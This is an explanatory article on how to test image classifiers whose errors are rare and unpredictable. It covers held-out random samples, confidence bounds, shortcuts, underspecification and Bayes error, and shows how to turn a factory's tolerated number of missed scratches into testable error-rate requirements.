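# Testing image classifiers that fail rarely and unpredictably, and certifying their accuracy

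## Image classifiers, errors and what a test can measure

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Factories use classifiers to find defective goods, and developers of self-driving vehicles use them to recognise obstacles. Almost all of today's classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer has adjusted to fit many labelled examples. A good classifier may be right 999 times in 1,000 and still fail on an image that looks ordinary, and nobody can predict which one. Testing a classifier means estimating, from a limited number of images, how often it will be wrong in use.

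Suppose a factory camera photographs a million painted metal parts a year, and a classifier labels each part "scratched" or "sound". About 0.5% of the parts, or 5,000 a year, are scratched, and the classifier is allowed to miss at most 10 of them. How could anyone show that it meets this limit before it goes into service?

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. The simplest classifier multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant offset. It does this once for each label, with different weights each time. Slides from a computer-vision course, Stanford CS231n (2025), give an example with just four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the offset is 3.2, so the score for "dog" is

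1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

Other weights give −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide has 61.95, which omits the offset). The classifier chooses the label with the highest score, "dog". If the picture shows a cat, that label is wrong, even though the arithmetic worked as designed.

Real images are larger. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. A neural network applies many layers of weighted sums in sequence, with a simple non-linear step between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The early layers compute intermediate numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into scores. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) works with a network whose last layer alone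 has 61,470 weights and offsets for 30 labels. A final formula usually rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The formula doesn't ensure that a label with 0.99 is right 99 times in 100, although people often read these numbers as probabilities.

The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* describes how to set the weights in two steps. The first is to define a "loss", a number that measures how bad the scores are on the training images, and the second is to search for the weights that make it as small as possible. The usual loss for one image is the negative logarithm of the number that the network assigns to the correct label. A scratched part that gets 0.9 for "scratched" adds 0.11 to the total, and one that gets 0.1 adds 2.30. The computer shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss and repeats this many thousands of times.

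An engineer who wrote a scratch finder by hand would have to define a scratch, perhaps as a bright line at least 2 mm long. Training a classifier requires no such definition, only labelled photographs, and produces a set of weights that fits them well. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) points out that the quantity optimised in training often differs from the performance the user cares about. For example, a factory may want few missed scratches, while training minimises a logarithmic loss.

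### A failed test without a fault to repair

Suppose the engineer tests her handwritten program on a 2.5 mm scratch and the program classifies the part as sound. She traces the run, finds the line that sets the minimum length to 3 mm instead of 2, corrects it and runs the earlier tests again. This one correction fixes how the program handles every scratch between 2 and 3 mm. Her method works only if the program behaves the same way each time and there is a well-defined way to tell the right output for each input. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) names these two conditions as the basis of traditional testing.

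When a trained classifier misses a scratch, the error does not point to a specific fault, because no single weight sets a minimum scratch length. The cause may lie in the training images, the network's structure or the training settings, all of which shape the behaviour of such systems alongside the code (*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, 2025). Wiesbrock (2026) concludes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that conventional bug fixing is impossible for these systems. That conclusion is now too strong, but the attempts at repair show why testing cannot return to the pattern used for conventional software.

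Adding a missed image to the training set and retraining, the obvious way to fix an error, changes far more than one answer. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of a 152-layer network that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, yet they differed on 10.4% of those photographs. If the differences split evenly between right answers turning wrong and wrong answers turning right, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong and leave the accuracy unchanged. Yan and colleagues call a right answer that turns wrong a "negative flip".

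Better networks produce negative flips too. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, replaced a network with a larger one that also had to distinguish twice as many classes. The error rate on the old classes fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images went from right to wrong (so 9.37% must have gone from wrong to right). The added classes probably caused some of the negative flips. In the factory, a retrained inspector that now catches last Tuesday's scratch may miss others that the old one caught, and the old test result no longer applies to it.

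Another approach is to repair only the part of the network that misbehaves. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 published repair methods on five image collections. The methods corrected more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. One method corrected 36.49% of the old network's mistakes but introduced new ones on 12.39% of all test images. The second percentage has the larger base, so comparing the two directly understates the harm.

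Large language models have made direct repair more plausible. Ropinski and Kranz had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the weights of image classifiers, for instance to stop a recurring confusion between two classes. Many edits worked on new images, but overall accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave language models small networks with deliberately damaged weights. GPT-6 Astra repaired all 59 networks whose correct behaviour could be worked out from the weights alone, but only 25 of the 79 where success depended on real data it had not seen. The models are improving quickly. On 30 hard instances covering repair and nine other operations, GPT-6 Astra passed 13 and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29.

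So a failed image may soon lead to a repair after all, but it will not show whether the repair is good. In all these studies, the researchers could tell a good repair from a bad one only by testing the repaired network on data not used in the repair and counting its errors.

### Why the verdict rests on a rate

If the inspector passes one scratched part, that alone cannot show that the inspector is unfit, because the factory can tolerate ten such parts a year. Wiesbrock makes the same point with a well-known image of a panda that a network labelled as a gibbon, arguing that someone who searches can probably always find such a counterexample and that a user may be quite content with one error in 10,000.

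A trained network's successes also reveal little about how it will handle similar samples. If the handwritten program finds scratches of 2.5 mm and 4 mm, the engineer has good reason to expect it to find one of 3 mm. But Nessler and colleagues warn that a trained network may fail on a sample that lies among three or four on which it works.

The missed scratch still matters, but how to treat it depends on how it was found. If it turned up among parts that the tester drew at random, it counts as an error and lowers the measured accuracy. If an inspector was looking for errors, say by photographing scratches in dim light, it must be left out of the count, because he picked the image for its difficulty. The classifier might miss just this one scratch in dim light, or nearly all of them. The tester can find out only by testing more images taken in dim light, which will again give a rate.

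### The quantities in a test

The *error rate* is the probability that the classifier is wrong on an image drawn at random from its conditions of use. For the scratch inspector, an error can be a *miss*, which is a scratched part with the label "sound", or a *false alarm*, which is a sound part with the label "scratched". A year might look like this:

| | Label "scratched" | Label "sound" |
|---|---|---|
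| 5,000 scratched parts | 4,990 | 10 misses |
| 995,000 sound parts | 990 false alarms | 994,010 |

There are 1,000 errors in a million parts, so the error rate is 0.1%. The program misses 10 of the 5,000 scratches, a miss rate of 0.2%, and its false-alarm rate is about 0.1%. Which of these rates a supplier quotes matters a great deal, because a program that called every part sound would miss all 5,000 scratches and still have an error rate of only 0.5%.

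Nobody knows the true rates before the year is over, so the tester estimates them from a *held-out test set*, meaning labelled images that had no influence on the classifier. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images for training and a separate 10,000 for testing. The factory might photograph 12,000 parts and set aside 2,000 of the images for testing. Nessler and colleagues require that no information about the test images reach the training, whether through related training images or through what the engineers know. Having one photograph of a part in the training set and another of the same part in the test set would break this rule. A study by You and colleagues found that some published repair methods had used part of the test set for the repair itself. Developers often keep a third set, usually called the validation set, for choosing between versions of a classifier. However, the Lamarr Institute's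 *Of Sisyphus and Heracles*, a German introduction to the subject, uses "validation" for the final, withheld set, so a reader of a test report should check what each set was for.

The held-out images must also be a *random sample*, in which every part that the inspector will meet has the same chance of selection. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both count correctly, but the accuracy is 90.7% when cats and dogs appear in the proportion in which they live in Germany, about four to three. In the factory, a random sample of 2,000 parts would contain only about 10 scratched ones, which makes it hard to judge how often the classifier misses a scratch.

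Even a perfect sample is subject to chance, so a tester reports an *upper confidence bound*, the largest error rate compatible with the result at a chosen *confidence level*. Suppose the inspector misses none of 1,500 randomly drawn scratched parts. At a confidence level of 95%, the upper bound on its miss rate is just under 0.2%, because if the true rate were 0.2% or more, a test with no misses would occur less than one time in twenty. A single miss among the 1,500 would raise the bound to 0.32%, and the tester could no longer claim that the inspector meets the requirement. The 95% describes the procedure. If 100 factories ran the same kind of test, each on its own sample, about 95 or more of them would get a correct bound.

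### Three claims that sound alike

"We tested it and it is reliable" can mean at least three things, and they call for very different evidence.

| Claim | For the scratch inspector | Evidence it needs | Effect of one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bound on the average error rate | It misses at most 0.2% of scratched parts, at 95% confidence | A random, held-out sample with correct labels | The bound rises |
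| A guarantee for one particular image | Its label for this photograph is right | Assumptions about how images vary, or a proof about this image together with a check of its label | None, unless it concerns this image |
| A guarantee for every image | It never misses a scratch | An exact definition of a scratch, and a proof that covers all possible images | The claim is false |

Random testing bounds only the average error rate, which reveals little about a particular case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions about a treatment come true for 95% of her patients. Her predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as she does better than 95% with the rest. The same problem can arise in inspection. With a miss rate of 0.2%, the classifier could miss every scratch of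 a kind that makes up 0.2% of all scratches. The yearly total would still be ten missed scratches, and the bound would still hold.

No statistical method can give each patient her own useful 95% guarantee without assumptions about the data. When measurements vary continuously, no two patients are exactly alike, so there are no repeated trials at any one point, and nothing rules out a sudden change at that point. Barber and colleagues cite a proof that any method that guarantees 95% for each patient, under every possible pattern of data, must predict ranges of infinite average length, which are of no use to a doctor.

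Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, that predictions be right 95% of the time for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to meet it is to be right 99.5% of the time overall, because even if all the errors fell into one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. They proved that no method can do essentially better than this. The theorems concern predictions of a number such as blood pressure, but a photograph of a part is just as unlikely to recur exactly. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats these limits as fundamental.

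The count therefore cannot provide a guarantee for a single image. For some networks, one can prove that no small change to a given image will alter its label. This doesn't prove that the label is correct, so someone must still check it by looking at the part.

No one can test a classifier on every possible image. A picture of the size used in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7398 possible pictures. A proof can cover them all without checking each one. In one of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to merge parts of two photo classifiers into a smaller network. It showed that certain units could never receive a negative input, whatever the photograph, and simplified them accordingly. All 70 of its merged networks passed. But what it showed was a fact about the networks' arithmetic, and Nessler and colleagues observe that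 a network can be formally verified only in special cases where somebody can write down explicitly what it should do. Nobody has a definition of "scratched" in terms of pixel values, which is why the factory trained a classifier on examples.

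## Why a classifier that is usually right still fails without warning

Labelled photographs rarely determine which rule a network should learn, because many rules fit the same training set but give different answers on new photographs. Engineers can later trace some of the resulting errors to a cause, such as a misleading background, but other errors depend only on the random numbers used to start training.

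### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance. Geirhos and colleagues use the term *shortcut* for a rule like this, which works on images like those in the training set but fails when the conditions change.

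The classifier could have separated the training pictures in at least three ways: by the outline of the shape, by its position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would score highly on a test set with the same layout, so the score can't show which one the classifier uses. Testing it on shapes of random size would reveal whether it counts white pixels, but somebody has to think of that rule first.

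Real photographs contain many such links. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, and a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals.

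The factory could make the same mistake. Suppose its staff photographed most of the scratched training parts on a repair bench, where the light is warmer than on the production line. The network could then learn to recognise warm light instead of scratches. If the test images came from the same batch of photographs, it would score very well, but the score wouldn't show how well it would work on the line. Testing it on parts drawn at random from the line would reveal the problem, even if nobody had thought of the light.

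The best-known shortcuts have weakened since 2020. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes ObjectNet as a collection of 50,000 photographs of objects in odd poses, from varied camera angles and against diverse backgrounds. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, labels 88.2% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly when it chooses among the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and 79.0% when it chooses among all 313 ObjectNet classes. On ImageNet itself, with 1,000 classes, it gets 85.4%. An unfamiliar background no longer ruins a large model's answers, but ObjectNet changes background, angle and pose together, so it cannot show how much each still matters.

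Geirhos and colleagues warned that larger datasets would not eliminate shortcuts. That warning still applies to the factory. No public benchmark covers the light on its repair bench, and a large model adapted with the factory's own photographs can still learn to use that light as a shortcut.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Even with a perfectly collected training set, a network's behavior would depend partly on chance. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. The copies scored 75.9% on ImageNet, with a spread of about 0.1 points. Yet two copies typically gave different labels to 16.0% of the ImageNet test photographs and to 50.9% of the photographs in ObjectNet. D'Amour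 and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

The 16.0% includes photographs on which the copies gave different wrong labels, so exactly one copy was right on at most 16.0%. Each copy therefore failed alone on at most 8.0% of the photographs, and both failed on at least 16.1%. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on only 5.8%. So at least two thirds of each copy's errors were on photographs the other also got wrong, and up to a third depended on the seed. The experiment by Yan and colleagues with two 152-layer networks points to a similar split, with about a quarter of each network's errors not shared by the other.

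*Perception Encoder* shows that models with similar ImageNet scores can still differ greatly on other tests. Its smallest model scores 78.4% on ImageNet, and a SigLIP 2 model of similar size from Google scores 78.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that had fooled an older network, the Perception Encoder model leads, 62.4% to 55.0%. On ObjectNet it trails, 71.9% to 73.6%. The two models differ in their training data and methods as well as their seeds, so this comparison is looser than the one from 2020. A buyer who saw only the ImageNet scores still could not tell which model suits the job.

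### Rare poses and awkward photographs

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, a network from Google, on computer-generated views of 30 digital models of vehicles and street objects. The network named the objects correctly in 83.2% of ordinary views. The researchers then turned and moved the objects at random, and for the median object the network was right in only 3.09% of the new views. Across all the objects, it produced 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels at least once.

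The error rate in traffic would be lower than 97%, because school buses are seldom upside down and some of the random positions put the object far from the camera. The experiment shows that the network correctly classifies only a small share of the possible views, but it doesn't measure how often the network would be wrong in use. Its failures on rare views would affect its use only when such a view occurs, for instance after an accident.

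Training on the failures helped mainly with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues added images of their 30 objects in difficult poses to the training set of another network, AlexNet. Its error rate on random poses of these objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but was still 89.2% on seven objects from the same classes that were not in the training set.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for failures among real photographs. For dragonflies alone, they downloaded 81,413 pictures and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten sections of each. They threw out a picture if either network was right on any section or gave the correct label a score above 15%. This left 8,925 pictures, about one in nine. A further step to vary the kinds of error reduced these to 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 clear ones by hand. The same procedure for 200 classes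 produced the 7,500 photographs of ImageNet-A.

DenseNet-121 labelled only about 2% of the photographs in ImageNet-A correctly, although it played no part in selecting them. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students got about 90% on ImageNet-A. The researchers kept only photographs that another network had mislabelled, so the low score doesn't measure how often such photographs occur. But it does show that networks of different designs shared many weaknesses. Some errors could be traced to networks associating wood with nails, snow with shovels, and feeders with hummingbirds.

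By 2025, the largest Perception Encoder model got 92.6% on ImageNet-A, slightly above the estimate for people, but it still failed on about 550 of the 7,500 photographs. The smallest model in the same family gets 62.4%, and a factory may well prefer a small model for its cameras. The photographs in ImageNet-A were selected because they fooled ResNet-50, and anyone who repeated the search against the largest Perception Encoder model would collect a new set on which it did badly.

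Progress on odd poses has been less even. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models rotated objects from 51 classes and had them choose between two labels. People were right 98.9% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, was right 97.7% of the time. The best pure vision network reached 70.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude also did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because they had fooled a network called EfficientNet, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the networks. On the other images, the best pure vision network still got only 82%.

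Later tests have mostly measured whether models can identify a rotation, not whether they can name the rotated object. In *RotBench* (2025), leading commercial models could usually tell that a photograph was upside down, but every model struggled to identify turns of 90° and 270°. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models could tell that an object had turned in 84.2% of cases. On two tests of how far it had turned, they scored 37.1% and 39.2%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 93.3% and 88.9%. These results do not measure classification errors, because a model can name an upside-down bus without knowing the angle. They do suggest that a model that names rotated objects correctly may not understand their geometry.

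Two further results are consistent with this, but neither is conclusive. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that SigLIP 2 lost much of its accuracy at extreme viewpoints when models had to mark out objects seen from new angles. *AdaLoop* (2026) compared models on two sets of visual puzzles, the second of which departed from the pattern of the first. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the first set and 80.6% on the second, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. Neither model had received special training for the first set, so the second may just be harder.

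### Tiny changes that alter the label

The panda that became a gibbon is an *adversarial example*. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) defines this as an altered image that lies within a small distance of a correctly labelled original but receives a different label. An attacker calculates the alteration, adjusting many pixels together. Alcorn and colleagues note that a camera has almost no chance of producing such a precise pattern by accident. Adversarial examples therefore matter most where somebody wants to deceive the classifier. For ordinary use, they show that a correctly labelled image can lie very close to one the classifier gets wrong.

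Ordinary movements can also cause errors. Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and changed one quantity at a time, such as the tilt or the horizontal position. The smallest change that produced an error was typically a rotation of about 8°, a sideways shift of 2 pixels or a 5.4% change in the object's apparent size. These figures probably overstate the danger for normal photographs, because the starting poses were random ones that the network happened to get right, and many may have been surrounded by poses that it got wrong. But Hendrycks and colleagues saw something similar in real pictures of a swimming alligator, where the label jumped from frame to frame between unrelated classes, including cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

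*RotBench* turned its photographs in steps of 90°, so it is unclear whether a tilt of 8° still causes errors in the best classifiers. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found a newer sensitivity in vision-language models, whose accuracy depends substantially on how many images a request contains and in what order they appear. A part could therefore pass or fail because of the other parts in the same request. If the factory used such a model, it would have to test it with images grouped as they are in production.

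### Images that do not settle the answer

Some errors would remain even with a perfect classifier. Suppose that a thin scratch and a streak of dust can produce exactly the same photograph, and that 70% of the parts behind such photographs really have a scratch. The best possible answer is "scratched", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The *Bayes error* is the average of this unavoidable error over all images. Zhang and Sun write it as

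Bayes error = E[1 − max P(y = k | x)],

where x is the image, y the true label, and the maximum runs over all labels k. For each image, the formula takes the probability of the most likely label, subtracts it from 1, and averages the result. If 1% of all photographs were as doubtful as the one above and the rest were clear, the Bayes error would be 0.3%.

The Bayes error sets a minimum for the total error rate, but a classifier can trade one kind of error for another. Suppose 50 of the year's 5,000 scratches look just like dust. If a classifier calls all such parts "sound", it misses 50 scratches, five times the limit. If it calls them "scratched", it catches all 50 but also rejects every part with that kind of dust. Better training cannot remove this choice, but a sharper camera or an air jet that blows off the dust might. Zhang and Sun also list the information lost when a camera captures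 or compresses an image as one cause of Bayes error.

Nobody can read the Bayes error directly from a set of photographs. Disagreement between people is a common hint, and Zhang and Sun point out that people give uncertain labels to more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10. But disagreement is only a rough guide, because an image can confuse people and still contain enough information for a classifier to label it correctly.

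On ImageNet, much of the apparent error comes from the labels. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 test photographs from 625 classes and found that 37.9% showed objects from several classes and 4.3% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. In total, the original label was wrong for 13.8% of the photographs. The table gives the accuracy of several models on the old labels, on the new ones, and on the 16,177 photographs whose only correct label is the original one.

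| Model | Original labels | New labels | One undisputed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| DINOv3 (largest version) | 84.2% | 85.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 76.4% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

The figures for the new labels are slightly inflated, because Kisel and colleagues count any answer as correct when a photograph has no valid label. Without those photographs, EVA-02's accuracy is 89.6%. The last column covers only photographs whose label is not in dispute. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, still fails on 3.6% of these, or nearly 600. Ambiguity explains many of current classifiers' recorded errors, but by no means all.

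EVA-02 also seems to have learned some of ImageNet's labeling mistakes. On photographs whose single correct label differs from the original ImageNet label, it is right 26.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for GPT-4o. If inspectors regularly overlook a certain kind of scratch when they label training images, their classifier could learn to miss it too.

### What "unpredictable" means

A trained classifier normally gives the same label to the same pixels every time, but its errors are unpredictable because nobody has a rule that picks out all the images it will get wrong. The only sure way to know whether it labels an image correctly is to run it on that image and compare its answer with the true label. Nessler and colleagues trace this unpredictability to training, which they call "pseudo-chaotic" because a slight change in the settings or the starting weights can lead to a very different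 network. They add that such networks often perform about equally well overall, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did.

Yet anyone can estimate the error rate if the test images are drawn at random. The errors need not follow a pattern, because the randomness comes from the choice of parts, not from the classifier. If the inspector misses 0.2% of scratches, it will miss between 4 and 16 of the 5,000 scratched parts in about 19 years out of 20, but nobody can tell from that rate which parts it will miss.

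Some failures are easier to foresee than others. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, separate errors on individual images from errors that affect whole classes, such as a tendency to confuse skiers with mountains. Their tool, DeepInspect, compares how often each network unit activates for each label and reports two labels as easily confused if their patterns are very similar. On average, 72.6% of these reports were correct. A classifier's confidence scores can also warn of some errors. So a tester may learn that dark red parts are prone to errors without knowing which one will be misclassified next.

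### Why a third image can fail between two that pass

If the simple classifier with one weighted sum per label gives "dog" the highest score on two images, it is guaranteed to do the same on any pixel-by-pixel blend of them. Each label's score for the blend is a weighted average of its scores for the two images, with the same weights used to blend the pixels. Since "dog" scores higher than every other label on both images, its average is also higher.

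The non-linear steps in a neural network break this guarantee. For example, a tiny network might take only the length of a scratch in millimetres as input. One unit computes the length minus 3, the other computes 3 minus the length, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The score for "scratched" is the sum of the two units' outputs, and the score for "sound" is always 0.2.

| Length | First unit | Second unit | Score for "scratched" | Label |
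|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | scratched |
| 3 mm | 0 | 0 | 0 | sound |
| 4 mm | 1 | 0 | 1 | scratched |

The network finds scratches of 2.5 mm and 4 mm but misses every scratch between 2.8 and 3.2 mm. If the training set contains no scratches in that range, training does not penalize the network for this gap. A real network has thousands of inputs and far more units, so it can have many such gaps.

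Blending two photographs pixel by pixel produces a double exposure, so a blend of pictures of a 2.5 mm and a 4 mm scratch is not a picture of a 3 mm scratch. Even the simple classifier's guarantee therefore does not cover the image the engineer cares about. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, the angles at which Inception-v3 was right formed several separate clusters, so a fire truck turning from one correctly classified angle to another could pass through angles at which the network failed.

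### Consequences for testing

An engineer can use the code of a handwritten program to choose which cases to test. If the code sets a minimum length of 2 mm, the engineer tries scratches just below, at and just above 2 mm. A network has no such line of code. The tester could instead list, say, ten lengths, twelve directions, eight paint colours, five levels of light and ten positions on the part, which gives 48,000 combinations. One photograph of each would still leave most of the variation within each combination untested. The list would also omit whatever nobody had thought of, as happened with the metal token on the X-rays. Testing from such a list can expose weaknesses, but the share of cases that fail is not the error rate in the factory, because some combinations occur there more often than others.

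Passing many tests on similar images adds little evidence that a classifier is accurate. A tester who photographs one scratched part a hundred times learns almost nothing about how the classifier will handle the year's other scratches. The test with no misses supported a bound of just under 0.2% on the miss rate because its 1,500 scratched parts were drawn separately at random. A test on 1,500 photographs of 15 parts would not support that bound.

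Negative flips can go unnoticed after retraining if the overall score stays the same. The ResNet-50 figures imply that at most about a third of that model's errors depended on the seed. If the same were true of a third of the scratch inspector's errors, a retrained version with the same miss rate could catch three of the ten scratches that the old one missed in a year but miss three others. It is worth keeping photographs of the old misses and checking every new version against them, which takes little work. But those photographs cannot reveal the three new misses, so the factory also needs to test the new version on a new random sample.

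## Stating the requirement: conditions of use and tolerated error rates

Before anyone selects test images, somebody has to write down the conditions in which the classifier will be used and how often it may fail in them. A requirement like "the system shall reliably detect scratches" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify which parts to sample or what error rate is acceptable.

Engineers rarely set a tolerated failure rate for conventional software. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation engineers give failure rates only to hardware. For software, they follow a development process that is stricter the more harm a failure could do. Pai argues that the share of images a trained classifier gets wrong in use is a failure probability like any other, so an engineer can set a limit for it.

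### Describing the conditions of use

The *application domain* means the conditions in which the classifier will work, described so exactly that a tester can draw images from them at random. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, asks for a description in three parts, which it calls a Stochastic Application Domain Definition. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, explain it with a classifier much like the scratch inspector, which checks painted metal parts at several sites in Austria. The factory's own definition might look like this:

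| Part of the definition | For the scratch inspector |
|---|---|
| How the images arise | Parts leave the paint oven and pass under a fixed camera, day and night, all year |
| Technical limits on the inputs | Red or blue parts up to 30 cm long; at least 10 pixels per millimetre; fixed exposure |
| How to draw a sample | Pick random moments in a year of production and take the next part each time |

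A second factory that paints its parts green can see from the technical limits that the test result doesn't apply to it. Interpreting the score also requires the sampling rule, because the score depends on the mix of parts tested, as it did with the cats and dogs. In the example from Schweighofer and colleagues, 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If the tester takes equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% could mean an accuracy of anywhere from 68% to 92% on the production line, depending on which colour causes the errors.

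Nobody can write the application domain of a real classifier as a formula. Nessler and colleagues therefore want a description of how someone could collect one random image at a time, worded so that independent engineers would understand it in the same way. Such a description can easily leave something out. TÜV Austria's auditors have come across developers who meant to sell their systems throughout Europe but had tested them only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

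Wiesbrock would replace much of the text with a probability model that lists the objects and conditions that can occur, how often each occurs and how they depend on one another. The customer and the developer could then settle their disagreements about the conditions of use before the test. The factory hardly needs such a model, because anyone can take parts off the line. A railway can't wait to collect enough real cases of people on the tracks, so it may need a model to decide how often each situation should appear in a test. But if the model's probabilities are wrong, the measured error rate will be wrong too.

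### From a yearly limit to an error rate

A *minimum performance requirement* is a measurable threshold, derived from the risks of the use, that the classifier must be shown to meet. Schweighofer and colleagues take the first thresholds from the business case and the law, then refine them through a risk analysis. Nessler and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual risk analysis, in which engineers take the likelihood of a failure as given and work out the risk. With a trained model, they first decide which risk is acceptable and then work out the likelihood of failure it allows.

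The factory accepts at most 10 missed scratches a year, and 5,000 of its million parts are scratched. The tolerated miss rate is therefore

p0 = 10 / 5,000 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

This number holds only if 0.5% of parts are scratched. If a worn conveyor belt doubled that share, an inspector with the same miss rate would let 20 scratched parts through. The requirement should therefore also state the share.

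The requirement should also specify whether "at most 10 a year" is a long-run average or a strict ceiling. An inspector with a miss rate of exactly 0.2% misses 10 scratches in an average year, but by chance more than 10 in about four years out of ten. If a contract made 10 a strict ceiling, the factory would need a miss rate of about 0.12% to stay within it in 19 years out of 20. Here, the factory means a long-run average, so 0.2% is the right limit.

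### A separate limit on false alarms

A classifier that rejected every part would never miss a scratch, so the factory also needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose its staff can recheck 6,000 rejected parts a year. About 5,000 of these will have a scratch, so the classifier can raise about 1,000 false alarms among the 995,000 sound parts, a rate of about 0.1%.

The two limits pull against each other. The classifier gives each part a score for "scratched", and the factory chooses the score above which it rejects the part. One classifier might behave like this:

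| Reject if the score exceeds | Missed scratches | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 5,000 | 5,004 |

Only the threshold of 0.2 meets both limits. A requirement on the overall error rate would favour 0.9, which gives the fewest errors in total but misses six times as many scratches as the factory can accept. Schweighofer and colleagues list reporting accuracy alone, when the two kinds of error carry different risks, among the typical mistakes they have found in audits. The factory must also fix the threshold before the test, because moving it afterwards changes both rates.

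### What counts as one case

If the camera takes three photographs of each part, the factory should count errors per part rather than per photograph, because a customer who receives a scratched part doesn't care how many of its photographs the classifier got right. This choice is harder and matters more for a moving camera.

Pai considers a system that warns pilots on the ground when they approach a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. A network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time. The chance of seven or more misses among the 12 is then

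Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12−i) ≈ 0.00005,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This is a quarter of the limit, so Pai requires the network to find the sign in only 90% of images.

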